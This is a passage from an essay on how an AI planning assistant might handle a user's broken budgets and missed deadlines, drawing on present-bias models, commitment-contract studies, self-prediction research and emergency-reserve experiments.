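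Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, follows the philosopher Harry Frankfurt in distinguishing *first-order* desires, such as wanting a cigarette, from *second-order* desires, which concern the desires we want to have or act on. Brown argues that who we really are depends on our second-order desires, even when we fail to act on them. On this view, a bad habit is a way of not being oneself, however long it lasts, so a year of £250 months wouldn't show that the real Maya is a £250 person. Brown criticises recommendation algorithms for frustrating people's second-order desires by relying on behaviour that reveals little about them.

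But his main example shows why this doesn't always support a holding plan. A lawyer chose her career to please her parents. When a colleague asks whether she always saw herself as a lawyer, she realises that she wants to paint. She had spent years planning around a legal career, and an assistant that kept her to those plans would have worked against the desire she now endorses. An earlier plan isn't necessarily more considered. Maya, for example, may have chosen £150 in ten seconds because it was a round number.

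People on the other side of the dispute regard holding someone to an old plan as a kind of paternalism towards the person who now chooses otherwise. On Monday, Maya doesn't know how tired she will be on Wednesday, or that an old friend will be in town. Wednesday's Maya also has to do the work, so it isn't enough that Monday's Maya and Friday's Maya agree with each other and outnumber her.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) gives this side some support. It defines being in control as being able to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them. Setting goals includes resetting them, so a person who can't change a goal has lost some control. An assistant that enforced £150 after Maya had decided on £200 would therefore reduce her control, even though she would save more. But the definition also requires that people reliably achieve their goals, so it doesn't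 support an assistant that gives way at every lapse. Maya doesn't set a new goal by spending Wednesday tidying files. She hasn't decided that the report matters less, and she may still intend to write it that evening.

The dispute becomes harder when the assistant influences what Maya wants. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) divide preferences into layers, from passing wants through practical goals to identity and values, and argue that it is unclear which layer should have authority. All the layers change over time, partly in response to the software people use. They would therefore limit how an AI system may change a person. One limit concerns conflict between the layers, and another depends on whether the person, looking back at the end, would endorse what happened.

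Later endorsement is a useful test, but an assistant could pass it for bad reasons. In the earlier case, the assistant quietly lets Maya's restaurant budget drift up to £280. By December she has a circle of friends who eat out together, thinks of herself as someone who enjoys good food, and is glad the budget grew. But the assistant helped bring about the friendships and tastes that lead her to endorse the change. Kanwal and Tran see this danger and also want limits on manipulation and on distorting people's beliefs. They discuss a stricter rule from earlier research, under which a system may act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing by every standard the person might come to hold. As they point out, doing nothing always passes this test, so a system following the rule would often do nothing. That is little help with a budget, where leaving the figure at £150 is also a choice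 with consequences.

Brown's side seems right that behaviour alone doesn't change a goal, and its opponents seem right that Maya can change one whenever she likes. An assistant can respect both points by treating her record as a reason to ask whether her goal has changed. On a quiet Sunday, it could show her the £150 target, the £250 she usually spends, and how the difference would affect her savings. If she chooses £200, she has changed her mind, and the assistant should stop counting £190 as a failure. If she raises the limit at nine in the evening while looking at a menu, the money is still hers to spend, but the assistant could reasonably ask again on Sunday before changing the target.

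How the assistant asks will affect the answer. Kanwal and Tran cite decades of research in which people's stated preferences shifted with the wording and order of the questions. Maya might well say yes to both "Do you still want to save £100 a month?" and "Shall I set a more realistic budget?", even though they concern the same £100.

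## When anticipating lapses helps and when it brings them forward

If Maya believes an accurate forecast of her lapses, she foresees them as a sophisticated person would. This can stop her from putting things off, but it can also make her give in sooner. O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999) show both effects with the same four numbers in *Doing It Now or Later*.

### A report to write and a film to see

In their first example, you have to write a report on one of the next four Saturdays, and you will miss that week's film. The films get better each week, and their values to you are 3, 5, 8 and 13. The report is worth the same whenever you write it, so only the missed film matters. With β at ½, you count a film you would miss in a later week at half its value. Someone with no present bias would write the report in week 1 and lose 3.

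A naive person waits in week 1 because today's film is worth 3 to her and next week's seems worth only ½ × 5 = 2.5. She waits again in week 2, when she compares 5 with ½ × 8 = 4, and in week 3, when she compares 8 with ½ × 13 = 6.5. In week 4 she has no choice and misses the film she most wanted to see.

A sophisticated person works backwards from the deadline, asking what she would do each week if she still hadn't written the report:

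- Week 4: she has to write, and loses 13.
- Week 3: writing costs 8 and waiting costs ½ × 13 = 6.5, so she would wait.
- Week 2: she knows that if she waits now she will end up writing in week 4. Writing costs 5 and waiting costs 6.5, so she would write.
- Week 1: writing costs 3. Waiting means writing in week 2, which costs ½ × 5 = 2.5, so she waits.

She writes in week 2 and loses 5. She has still procrastinated, but only once.

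In the second example there is no report. You have a voucher for one of the four films and can't afford to pay for another. Someone with no present bias would wait for the last film. The naive person plans to do the same, and in weeks 1 and 2 she holds out, since the last film seems worth ½ × 13 = 6.5 and the films on offer are worth only 3 and 5. In week 3 she gives in and sees the film worth 8. The sophisticated person again works backwards:

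- Week 3: today's film is worth 8 and waiting is worth 6.5, so she would use the voucher.
- Week 2: waiting means seeing the week 3 film, worth ½ × 8 = 4. Today's is worth 5, so she would use the voucher.
- Week 1: waiting means seeing the week 2 film, worth ½ × 5 = 2.5. Today's is worth 3, so she uses the voucher.

She ends up with the worst film of the four. In week 1 she would much rather have the last film than the first, but to get it she would have to hold out in weeks 2 and 3, and she rightly expects that she won't. If she gives in now, she misses only the film she would have seen otherwise, which isn't much better. O'Donoghue and Rabin compare this to a prisoner's dilemma repeated a known number of times. Each player expects the other to cheat in the last round, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning rules out cooperation in every earlier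 round.

In their account, foresight helps when expecting to lapse later makes a lapse now seem more harmful, and hurts when it makes a lapse now seem less harmful. Even a slight bias can do a lot of damage this way. Suppose β is 0.9 and a treat worth 1 grows by 10% a week for twenty weeks. A naive person takes it in week 19, when it is worth about 5.6. A sophisticated person takes it in the first week. With unpleasant tasks, the naive person is the one who can lose heavily from a slight bias, by putting the task off many times.

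The result for temptations has exceptions. Suppose three weekly films are worth 6, 11 and 21, and β is still ½. With one voucher, a sophisticated person sees the first film. With two vouchers and a limit of one film a week, she skips it. If she used a voucher now, she would use the other next week, for a total of 6 + ½ × 11 = 11.5. Skipping this week leaves her with the two better films, worth ½ × (11 + 21) = 16. O'Donoghue and Rabin think foresight probably helps more often than it harms in real life. They also suspect a little uncertainty about one's later behaviour could weaken the unravelling, though they don't work this out.

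### What this means for a forecast

If Maya is naive about a report, an assistant can help by telling her that she will probably put it off next week too. Her restaurant budget is more like the voucher. Suppose she wants to save £60 for a birthday dinner at the end of the month, and the assistant correctly predicts that she will spend it before then. If she believes the prediction, she has less reason to skip eating out tonight, because she expects to miss the birthday dinner either way.

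The assistant could avoid this by offering to book and prepay the birthday dinner when it gives the forecast. In the film example, a sophisticated person would commit in week 1 to seeing the last film, because at that point she values it at 6.5 and the film on offer at 3. A naive person would see no need to commit. So the forecast may lead Maya to accept a commitment, which may then prevent the forecast from doing harm.

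Predicting lapses more accurately doesn't always improve behaviour. In *Naive Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting*, Sarver (2024) reworks the report example for people who foresee only part of their bias. Their true β is ½, but they expect it to be higher in future.

| β she expects in future | When she writes | What she loses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.625 to 1 | Week 4 | 13 |
| About 0.615 to 0.625 | Week 1 | 3 |
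| 0.5 to about 0.615 | Week 2 | 5 |

The middle row has the best result, but it depends on a mistaken forecast. Someone who expects a β of 0.62 thinks she would wait in week 2 and write in week 3. Waiting now therefore seems worse (½ × 8 = 4) than writing now (3), so she writes at once. No assistant could aim for such a narrow range of forecasts, and a slightly more optimistic one would have her writing in week 4. Sarver proves that for any given task, a forecast close enough to the truth leads to the same behaviour as an exact one. But how close it must be depends on the task, and for any error, however small, he can construct a task where that error is very harmful.

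### Changing the steps

A planner can also change Maya's options. *Time-Inconsistent Planning* (Kleinberg and Oren, 2014) represents a project as a *task graph*, a network whose points are stages of progress and whose arrows are steps, each with a cost. At each point, a naive person adds up the costs along every route to the goal, counting the next step in full and multiplying later ones by β. She takes the first step of the route with the lowest total, then recalculates from there. If the goal carries a reward, she gives up once even the lowest total exceeds β times the reward.

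In their example of abandonment, a project has two steps, which take 1 and 4 units of effort, and a reward of 7. Let β be ½, and call the steps gathering notes and writing.

- At the start, the project seems to cost 1 + ½ × 4 = 3, and the reward seems worth ½ × 7 = 3.5. Maya gathers the notes.
- With the notes done, writing costs 4 and the reward still seems worth 3.5. She gives up, having spent 1 for nothing.

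With an accurate forecast, the assistant could save Maya that wasted unit of effort by telling her not to start. But the project is worth doing, since it takes 5 units of effort and the reward is worth 7. Suppose the assistant instead divides the writing into two sittings of 2 units each. When she reaches the first, the remaining work seems to take 2 + ½ × 2 = 3 units, so she carries on. The second sitting takes 2 units, and she finishes.

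*Chunking Tasks for Present-Biased Agents* (Halpern and Saraf, 2023) works out the best way to split a step. If the step is on the route that takes the least effort and the planner can divide it in two, the first piece should contain a share (1 − β)/(2 − β) of the work, which is a third when β is ½. Maya put off her original report because it took 6 units of effort and seemed worth only 5. Split into pieces of 2 and 4, the report seems to take 2 + ½ × 4 = 4 units at the first sitting and 4 at the second. Both are below 5, so she does both pieces. With more pieces, the work should start easy and get progressively harder. As the number of pieces grows, behaviour approaches that of someone with no bias.

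The first piece still has to include some real work. People often tell procrastinators to just open the document, but in this model Maya can turn to something else after each piece, and opening the document would leave her with the same 6 units to do. Halpern and Saraf suggest that a to-do list app could split tasks automatically. But they assume that work can be divided at any point, that stopping and restarting takes no effort, and that the planner has the right value of β. If picking the report up again took Maya more than 1 unit of effort, the second piece would take more than 5 and she would stop, having already put in 2.

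Removing options can also help, which never happens with someone whose preferences are consistent. In the four-week example, a deadline at the end of week 2 would make the naive person write then and lose 5 instead of 13. In the voucher example, suppose the cinema refuses vouchers in week 3. A sophisticated person was never going to use hers that week, but the refusal changes what she does earlier. In week 2 she now compares 5 with 6.5 and waits. Because she expects this, she also waits in week 1, and she sees the best film. Blocking one especially tempting evening might therefore help Maya's budget more than a warning every night.

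A penalty makes an option less attractive without removing it. Albers and Kraft (2017), in *On the Value of Penalties in Time-Inconsistent Planning*, prove that with well-placed penalties, the reward needed to keep someone going can be as little as β times what it would be with removals alone. Their proof uses a long path of small steps with a demanding shortcut available at every point. If the planner removes the shortcuts, the path looks too long and the person gives up. A small penalty on each shortcut makes her prefer to take one small step first and use the shortcut next time. She puts off the shortcut in the same way at every point and reaches the end without incurring a penalty.

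### Steering someone past their own plan

Belova, Dementiev and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Approach to Guiding a Present-Biased Agent*, study a planner who wants someone to complete particular steps and can both remove and add options. In their example, Bob is building a document-analysis tool and his team leader, Alice, needs him to evaluate it properly. His β is ½, so the reward of 36 seems worth 18. His options include:

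- a thorough route that includes the evaluation, with steps costing 10, 10 and 10, which seems to cost 20
- a simplified route, with steps costing 10, 8 and 8, which seems to cost 18
- a shortcut, with steps costing 10, 2 and 10, which seems to cost 16

Bob takes the shortcut. If Alice removes it, he takes the simplified route, and she still doesn't get her evaluation. So she also adds a link with cost 1 from the end of the simplified route's first step to the thorough route. Bob still starts on the simplified route. After one step, finishing it seems to cost 8 + ½ × 8 = 12, while switching seems to cost 1 + ½ × 20 = 11, so he switches and does the evaluation.

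This works only because Bob doesn't foresee what he will do. From the start, the route he ends up following seems to cost 10 + ½ × 21 = 20.5, more than the 18 he thinks the reward is worth. If Alice had told him he would take that route, and he had believed her, he would not have started. An assistant that steered Maya this way would have to withhold a forecast that might otherwise help her.

Finding the best changes is also hard for a computer. Belova and colleagues prove that finding the fewest changes that will work is NP-hard (no known method solves every large case quickly), even when the network is almost as simple as a branching tree. The problem becomes manageable if the network is tree-like and the total effort of a route can take only a few different values. An assistant could help limit those values by rounding each step's effort to one of a few sizes. When the planner can only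 remove options, Albers and Kraft report that even coming within a factor of √*n*/3 of the best solution is NP-hard, where *n* is the number of stages. For penalties, they give a fast method that always comes within a factor of 2.

Maya's plans are small enough that this hardly matters. If the assistant could remove any of ten options, a phone could check all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations almost instantly. The assistant's bigger problem is that it doesn't know her β.

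### Contracts that people choose and then break

People can also change their own options with a *commitment contract*, under which they lose money or freedom if they don't do what they planned. Maya could agree to pay a penalty if she doesn't write on Wednesday. Writing takes 6 units of effort and its benefit seems worth 5 in the moment, so a penalty of just over 1 would be enough. But suppose she thinks her β is 0.55 when it is really 0.5. She expects the benefit to seem worth 5.5 and chooses a penalty of 0.6. On Wednesday, writing seems to leave her 1 unit worse off, which is more than the penalty, so she pays the penalty and still has no report.

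John (2018), in *When Commitment Fails*, argues that many real contracts fail like this. She worked with a bank in the Philippines to offer a new savings account to half of 913 low- and middle-income people. Those who opened one promised regular deposits and chose their own penalty for stopping. The offer raised average bank savings by 429 pesos, about $10, nearly three times as much as an account that only restricted withdrawals. Yet 55% of those who opened the account broke the contract and lost between 150 and 300 pesos, roughly a day's wage. More than half of these failures came immediately after the opening deposit, so few of these people had saved much before then.

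John doubts that bad luck explains this, because most clients either stopped at once or completed the whole plan. Her survey measures are consistent with people only partly understanding their bias. Those who seemed to understand it better were less likely to sign up, and if they did, they chose higher penalties and failed less often. Her model also suggests that a minimum penalty helps only if it is high enough to make people follow through or deter them from signing up, and that a lower one just makes failure more expensive.

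In the other studies that John reviewed, often fewer than half of the people who signed up followed through. Data-entry workers in one study were an exception, meeting their targets 97% of the time. They had chosen cautious targets, and missing one halved their pay for the day. John also warns against treating every broken contract as a loss, since people may gain from trying. In a study of smokers, two-thirds of those who signed up failed the final nicotine test, but offering the contract still raised the share who quit by 3 percentage points.

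*Who Chooses Commitment?* (Carrera, Royer and colleagues, 2019) tested commitment contracts with 1,248 members of a US gym. Members expected to go 11.5 times in the next four weeks, but those with no incentive went 7.2 times. The researchers offered each member a choice between $80 for certain and $80 only if they went at least 12 times. About half chose the conditional payment, though it could only lose them money. It added about 3.5 visits among those who had wanted it, but 35% of people who took up contracts missed their target. The researchers estimate that those who chose the 12-visit contract were on average $18.69 worse off, even counting the health benefits.

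Some of them may not have been trying to control themselves. Nearly half of those who chose a contract to go more often also accepted one that paid only if they went *less* often than the same target. Carrera and colleagues attribute this to errors in valuing the offers, or to participants feeling they ought to accept. So if Maya agrees to a penalty her assistant proposes, that is weak evidence that she needs one.

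The experiment also tested ways to make members' forecasts more realistic. Showing members a graph of their own past visits did not change their forecasts. In a later version, members also had to estimate their average from the graph, and learned that earlier participants had overestimated by about one visit a week. This lowered their forecasts, and fewer of them chose contracts to go more often. An assistant that only shows Maya her log may leave her as optimistic as before.

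Carrera and colleagues estimate that paying everyone $1.90 a visit would have produced the same average increase in visits more efficiently. A payment per visit gives people the same encouragement every day, whereas a target of 12 lets them put off most of their visits until the end of the month. An assistant can't usually pay its user, but it can avoid making everything depend on one total. For a £150 restaurant budget, a small transfer from savings after each week of overspending would be gentler than a large penalty on the last day and would take effect sooner.

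### What the models leave out

O'Donoghue and Rabin's examples assume that people know weeks ahead how unpleasant or enjoyable each option will be, and that β never changes. In all of these models, lapses come only from present bias. O'Donoghue and Rabin, like Carrera and colleagues, judge who ends up better off by people's long-run preferences, so they treat what Maya wants on Monday for Wednesday as correct. Belova and colleagues acknowledge that the task-graph model omits some known psychology.

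In the model, a forecast changes only what a person expects to do later. The most important omission for an assistant is any effect on how hard the work feels or how much she wants to finish. Real people may find a forecast discouraging or take it as a challenge, and experiments on goals and predictions offer evidence about which is more common. Even small effects of this kind could change her decision. With the assistant's outline, writing on Wednesday came out ahead by only 0.5. If seeing "40%" made the work feel just 1 unit harder, she wouldn't write. If it made her so keen to prove the assistant wrong that finishing on Friday was worth 13 instead of 10, the sum would be −6 + 6.5 = 0.5, and she would write even without the outline.

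## Whether ambitious or realistic plans get more done

Maya budgets £150 a month for restaurants but usually spends £250. A realistic planner would raise the budget to £250. That may lead her to spend more, because a budget can reduce people's spending even when they exceed it.

### Budgets that people break

Evidence for this comes from Money Dashboard, a British app that combines a user's bank and card accounts. In *The Influence of Budgets on Consumer Spending*, Lukas and Howard (2021) analysed more than 350 million transactions that the app's users made between 2014 and 2016. The app imported transactions from the year before each person joined, so the researchers could see what people spent before they set their first budget.

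| | Dining and drinking | Groceries | Fuel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of budgets | 2,479 | 2,618 | 1,127 |
| Spending compared with the budget, adjusted for price changes | 34% over | 24% over | On budget |
| Fall in spending in the first month | 15% | 7% | 24% |
| Fall in spending by the fourth month | 27% | 10% | 11% |

Users overspent their dining budgets by about a third, yet they spent less on dining than before, and the reduction grew over the following months. The fuel results are harder to interpret because fuel prices fell by about 16% during the period.

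These users chose to set budgets, so something other than the budgets may have caused the fall. Some may have set one because they had just had an expensive month, and others because they had already decided to cut back. Either way, their spending would probably have fallen anyway. Lukas and Howard compared them with users who set no budget but had similar ages, salaries and habits of checking the app. Those with budgets cut their monthly spending on dining by about £40 more, but the researchers didn't match people on earlier spending, so the comparison doesn't fully solve the problem. An expensive month would explain an immediate drop better than one that keeps growing, but a decision to cut back could explain both.

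In their second study, they recruited 450 Americans online to record their spending for a week, and 340 finished. Half, chosen at random, estimated what they would spend that week. The other half first estimated what they had spent the previous week, a standard method for making forecasts more realistic.

| | Average forecast | Average spending | Spending divided by forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast only | $190 | $374 | 1.97 |
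| Recalled last week first | $255 | $498 | 1.95 |

The method raised forecasts by about a third, but spending also rose by about a third, so the forecasts were no more accurate. If this result is right, asking Maya to be realistic about her spending could lead her to spend more. But the study lasted only a week and relied on people's own reports, and those who had just thought about last week's purchases may have recorded this week's more carefully. Participants also estimated their total expenses rather than setting a limit on one kind of spending.

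Lukas and Howard (2023), in *The influence of budgets on consumer spending*, added a field experiment with members of a Canadian credit union. From the three studies, they concluded that budgets are "wildly optimistic" but do help people spend less, and that people were still reducing their spending six months after setting one. They also found that impulsive people exceeded their budgets by more, mainly because they set lower budgets and not because they spent more. An assistant that judged Maya's self-control by how far she exceeds £150 could therefore mistake an ambitious target for weak will.

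A limit on a single purchase can also backfire. *When Budgeting Backfires* found that shoppers who were focused on a price limit sometimes preferred more expensive, higher-quality items, apparently because the limit led them to consider price and quality separately. A £30 cap on tonight's dinner might therefore work less well than a monthly budget.

### Predictions that come true

Predicting a good deed can make people more likely to do it. In an experiment published in 1980, S. J. Sherman asked students to predict whether they would agree to spend three hours collecting money for the American Cancer Society. About half said they would. When later asked to do it, 31% of those who had made a prediction agreed, compared with 4% of those who hadn't. The students had overestimated how willing they were, but Sherman called such errors "self-erasing" because making the prediction brought their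 behaviour closer to it.

Predicting a behaviour can also make people less likely to do it. Sherman asked other students whether they would sing the American national anthem over the telephone, and 44% predicted that they would. When asked to do it, 42% sang, compared with 68% of those who had made no prediction. Spangenberg and Greenwald (1999), in *Social Influence by Requesting Self-Prophecy*, argue that in both cases people moved towards the behaviour they thought more respectable, which meant volunteering for the charity and refusing to sing. On that reading, predicting that she would finish late wouldn't necessarily make Maya do so, since missing a deadline isn't respectable.

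*Increasing Voting Behavior by Asking People if They Expect to Vote* (Greenwald, Carnot and colleagues, 1987) reports the best-known test. The researchers telephoned 60 students the night before the 1984 US presidential election and asked about half of them whether they expected to vote. All of those said yes. Leaving out four students whose claims the researchers couldn't check, 87% of those who were asked voted, compared with 62% of the others. But the result only just reached statistical significance, and a similar experiment on registering to vote found no clear effect.

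The voting result has not held up well. In *Self-prophecy effects and voter turnout*, Gerber, Orlich and Smith (2003) repeated the experiment by calling registered voters in a New England town before a presidential primary in 2000. Their group was larger and more representative, and they found no increase in turnout. According to J-PAL's *Self-Prophecy Effects and Voter Turnout in the United States*, they also separated making a prediction from giving a reason to vote, which the original study had combined. Neither affected turnout, alone or together.

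One possible explanation is that making a prediction has little effect on people who already know what they usually do. Spangenberg and Greenwald describe an experiment before a 1987 primary in Seattle in which making a prediction clearly raised turnout only among people who had voted fairly often. Three-quarters of those who rarely voted still predicted that they would vote, but few did. Maya's record of four reports in ten would put her in the middle group. But Gerber and colleagues looked for this pattern in their own data and found no effect, whatever people's voting record.

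Asking people whether they intend or expect to do something has a small average effect across many kinds of behaviour. *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior* (Wood, Conner and colleagues, 2015) combined 116 tests and estimated an effect of 0.24 standard deviations. At that size, a randomly chosen person who had been asked would do more of the behaviour than a randomly chosen person who hadn't about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if the question had no effect. The effect was larger for students and for easy or socially desirable behaviour.

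Even 57% may be too high. Rodrigues, French and Sniehotta (2016), in a commentary on this research, point out that Wood and colleagues included studies without random assignment. Rodrigues and colleagues' own review of 33 randomised studies of health behaviour found an effect of only 0.09, which would reduce the 57% to between 52% and 53%. It also found signs that researchers were more likely to publish positive results. Two large trials, on bowel cancer screening and organ donation, found no effect. Rodrigues and colleagues add that researchers still need to compare these questions with ordinary reminders, which an assistant can send anyway.

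So asking Maya "Will you finish by Friday?" probably won't help much. She has usually answered that question before the assistant could ask it, and she has still been late six times out of ten. These experiments also tested people's predictions about themselves, and an AI's prediction may affect people differently.

### Finishing earlier or only starting earlier

Predictions seem to matter more when a person can finish the job in one sitting. In four experiments in *Finishing on time*, Buehler, Peetz and Griffin (2010) exposed people to an early or late date before they estimated when they would finish a task. This technique, called anchoring, led people to predict a relatively early or late finish. Those who predicted an earlier finish did finish earlier if the task took a single session, but the prediction made no difference if it took several. Buehler and colleagues conclude that an optimistic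 prediction helps people get started, but that its influence fades over a long project.

Maya's report is one of the longer tasks, at about fourteen hours. An ambitious date might get her to open the file on Tuesday instead of Wednesday without getting the report to the client any sooner. This weakens the case for keeping Friday to make her faster, but it also suggests that she could use ambitious dates for smaller pieces of work. If the assistant divides the report into five sittings, "finish the data section this morning" is the kind of task that early predictions sped up. These experiments didn't test whether a series of such predictions would bring a whole project forward, and interruptions between sittings might cancel the gain.

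### Slack that people try not to use

The best evidence for slack comes from plans that keep a demanding target but allow a few misses. Sharif and Shu (2021), in *Nudging persistence after failure through emergency reserves*, define an emergency reserve as slack that a person can use if necessary, but with slight psychological discomfort, such as two "emergency skip days" in a week of exercise or 20 emergency dollars in a budget.

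The researchers tested the idea on students and staff at an American university who wanted to get fitter. After a week of normal walking, each participant received a daily target 20% above their average. They then randomly assigned 273 people to one of four goals for the next four weeks. Nobody earned or lost money based on whether they met their goal.

| Goal | Days a week on target | Steps a day | On target the day after the week's first miss |
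|---|---|---|---|
| Five days a week | 3.1 | 6,662 | 42% |
| Seven days a week | 2.8 | 6,678 | 38% |
| Seven days, with two skips a week | 4.0 | 7,754 | 60% |
| Seven days, with eight skips over the four weeks | 3.8 | 7,981 | 54% |

A goal of walking five days a week requires the same amount of walking as a goal of seven days with two skips allowed. Yet people with weekly skips met their target on almost one more day a week than people with the five-day goal, and they were much more likely to recover after a miss. Making the goal easier did little good by itself, since the five-day and seven-day groups walked about the same distance.

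Sharif and Shu think that reserves work in two ways. People aim for the full seven days because they don't want to use a skip, and if they do use one, they still feel they are making progress. Some of the second benefit may have come from the spreadsheet on which participants recorded their steps. It showed a blue bar for each successful day and for each day they used a skip. People with the five-day goal saw an empty space when they missed a day, even if they were still on course for the week.

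The earlier write-up, *Designing More Effective Goals by Using Emergency Reserves* (Sharif and Shu, 2016), reports that people who missed a day without using a skip, for instance because they had none left, did about as well the next day as people without reserves, so running out of slack caused no obvious backlash. But the monthly allowance helped only people with relatively high self-control to do better than those with the plain seven-day goal. The weekly allowance helped people at every level of self-control, which suggests that an assistant should provide slack in small, regular amounts.

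In the walking study, people decided for themselves when to use a skip, so Sharif and Shu ran an online experiment with 1,206 people in which they controlled who failed. Participants played word-search games with a goal of four points, five points, or five points with one emergency point available. The researchers made the second game very hard for half of them. After failing it, people with the emergency point attempted an average of 2.0 of the three remaining games, compared with 1.8 for the four-point goal and 1.5 for the five-point goal. The difference between the emergency-point and four-point groups was small and statistically uncertain, although the emergency-point group also completed more games. The task was trivial, and no one else depended on the result.

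Some habit apps use a similar idea. Duolingo, a language-learning app, counts how many days in a row a person has practised and offers "streak freezes" that protect the count when they miss a day. Without a freeze, a single missed day would erase a year's count and give the person a reason to give up. But a streak measures how regularly someone uses the app, so a longer streak doesn't show that they have learned more of the language.

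Relapse prevention, a treatment for addiction, also includes planning for lapses, but without permitting them. Therapists help people who are trying to stop drinking decide in advance what they will do if they have a drink, such as leaving the bar and calling someone, but the goal is still not to drink at all. They encourage people to see one drink as a slip after which they can still stop, because people who take it as proof that they have no willpower may carry on drinking. The treatment also teaches people to recognise and avoid risky situations, so its overall results can't show how much planning for slips contributes.

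For Maya's restaurant spending, this research favours a target with a reserve over a budget of £250, though it doesn't support every reserve. If her assistant set a target of £150 and a reserve of £100, she would need nearly all of the reserve in a typical month, and it would soon stop feeling like something for emergencies. A reserve works partly because people are reluctant to use it. In another of Sharif and Shu's experiments, described in the UCLA Anderson Review, people with a reserve persisted longer at a game than people who had to pass it to reach their goal. A target of £200 with a £50 reserve would be closer to what the researchers tested. She might also prefer it, since *The Benefits of Emergency Reserves in Goal Preference and Persistence* found that people like goals with reserves and do better with them.

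### When extra room makes things worse

Extra time can make people less likely to do something at all. In an experiment published in 2010, Suzanne Shu and Ayelet Gneezy gave people pastry shop certificates that were valid for either three weeks or two months. Among those with three weeks, 31% used the certificate, compared with 6% of those with two months. Other people had expected the longer period to produce more visits. Critics of accommodating plans fear this pattern. Dread of the task can't be its only cause, because it appeared with something pleasant.

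A longer deadline can also make a task seem harder, as Meng Zhu, Rajesh Bagchi and Stefan Hock reported in 2019. In their studies, people with more time were willing to spend more on a task, but were also more likely to put it off or abandon it. If Maya's assistant gives her thirteen days for a report instead of the previous ten, she may assume it is a bigger job and do research the client doesn't need.

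These results are evidence that slack can enable lapses, but they don't show that it usually does. No client is waiting on a pastry certificate, and a person who forgets to use one loses very little. The people studied also knew about the extra time from the start. The situation is different when an assistant adds three days to the date it gives a client while Maya keeps working towards her own target, at least until she starts to think of the client's date as the real one.

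People with strict plans may give up after the first miss. Sharif and Shu review several examples. In one study, people who missed a deadline took longer to hand in their work than people who had never set one. In another, researchers told dieters that a snack was either high or low in calories, although the calories were the same. Those who thought they had broken their diet went on to eat more ice cream. After an industrial laundry introduced attendance awards, previously punctual workers were late more often once they had missed a single day.

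Adding time doesn't remove this risk, because a person who misses Tuesday has still missed a deadline. The extra days make a miss less likely only if the person doesn't use them up. A reserve has the advantage of changing what a miss means as well as how often it happens. So for Maya's gym plan, four days a week with one skip allowed might work better than a strict four days or a plain three.

### How a correction can lower expectations

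Whether a realistic plan does harm depends on how much the plan affects a person's behaviour. Suppose Maya's assistant plans ten days for a report, she takes thirteen, and it plans thirteen days for the next one. If reports take her thirteen days regardless of the plan, the change simply corrects an error, and the next report arrives on time.

But suppose she always takes 1.3 times as long as planned. Then she takes 16.9 days to finish the report under the thirteen-day plan. The assistant corrects the plan again, to 16.9 days, and she takes 22. Each correction is reasonable given the last result, but after two of them she takes nine days longer over the same work, which neither she nor the assistant intended.

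Most people probably fall between these extremes. A simple way to describe this is

time taken = *a* + *b* × time planned,

where *a* is the part that doesn't depend on the plan and *b* is how strongly she responds to it. All three of the following cases start with the same ten-day plan and the same thirteen-day result.

| How Maya responds | First report | Second report | Third report | Eventual result |
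|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes 13 days (*a* = 13, *b* = 0) | Plan 10, takes 13 | Plan 13, takes 13 | Plan 13, takes 13 | 13 days |
| Partly follows the plan (*a* = 6.5, *b* = 0.65) | Plan 10, takes 13 | Plan 13, takes 15 | Plan 15, takes 16.2 | About 18.6 days |
| Always takes 1.3 times the plan (*a* = 0, *b* = 1.3) | Plan 10, takes 13 | Plan 13, takes 16.9 | Plan 16.9, takes 22 | Keeps rising |

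When *b* is below 1, the plan settles at *a*/(1 − *b*). The middle case is perhaps the most worrying, because the forecast eventually becomes accurate. Designers who judged the assistant only by accuracy would think it had succeeded, even though Maya now spends over five days longer on each report than she did when its forecasts were wrong.

The diary study looked like the third case, since people in both groups spent nearly twice their forecasts. The budgeting app's data fall between the first case and the second, with each extra £1 in a user's dining budget going with about 27p more spending. If Maya responded similarly, raising her budget from £150 to £250 would increase her spending from £250 to about £277. If the assistant kept raising the budget to match, she would end up spending about £288. The true effect could easily be smaller, because people who eat out a lot presumably set larger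 budgets, and Lukas and Howard didn't adjust this figure for past spending. For reports, the research on completion times suggests a result nearer the first case, in which a realistic date does little harm.

### How an assistant could tell

The assistant can't distinguish these cases from a log in which every plan was for ten days. It has to see what happens when the plan changes, and the first correction provides some evidence. If the assistant extends the plan from ten days to thirteen and Maya finishes on time, the correction worked. If she is late again by about the same proportion, the assistant should stop adding time and look for another remedy.

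The assistant needs to compare similar jobs to tell whether the plan affects how long Maya takes. Long reports get long plans and also take a long time, so a log of mixed work could make it seem that she follows the plan when she is only responding to the size of the job. With her agreement, the assistant could choose at random between a ten-day and a thirteen-day target for reports of about the same length. If she always takes 1.3 times the plan, her average times under the two targets would differ by 3.9 days. But if her times typically vary by about four days for other reasons, the assistant would need around 17 reports under each target to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. At Maya's pace, that could take years. Restaurant spending would be quicker to test, because she could alternate between two weekly limits for a few months.

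The assistant can learn more from each report by looking at how she uses the time. If three extra days lead her to start three days later and work the same number of hours, the extra time is only delaying the work. If she starts at the usual time but works twenty hours instead of fourteen, the job is growing, which she may or may not think worthwhile. If nothing changes except that the planned date now matches the actual one, the new date is harmless.

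### Separating the target from the forecast

The assistant can show Maya an ambitious target to work towards but use its forecast for decisions that would go badly if she missed the target. Howard and Lukas (2024) recommend a similar division in *Here's How To Build a Better Personal Budget*. For everyday spending, they suggest a budget 20–25% below what a person usually spends. For a large commitment such as a mortgage, they recommend a realistic prediction that includes unusual costs such as car repairs.

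For Maya, their advice would mean a restaurant target of about £190 to £200, less ambitious than her own £150. The assistant would still use £250 when working out whether she can afford the £1,200 holiday. It should also allow for expenses she is likely to forget. *We tend to underestimate our future expenses*, in The Conversation, describes a study in which 187 Canadian credit-union members spent about C$100 a week more than they had predicted. Prompting people to think about unexpected costs made their predictions much more accurate.

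This arrangement also prevents the feedback loop if the assistant uses Maya's results to update the forecast without automatically changing the target to match. For a report, her target stays at ten days and the client is told thirteen. If Maya always takes 1.3 times her target, she keeps finishing in thirteen days instead of drifting to 22. If she would take thirteen days under any plan, the client's date is still accurate, so the assistant can protect the client before it knows whether Maya's target affects how long she takes.

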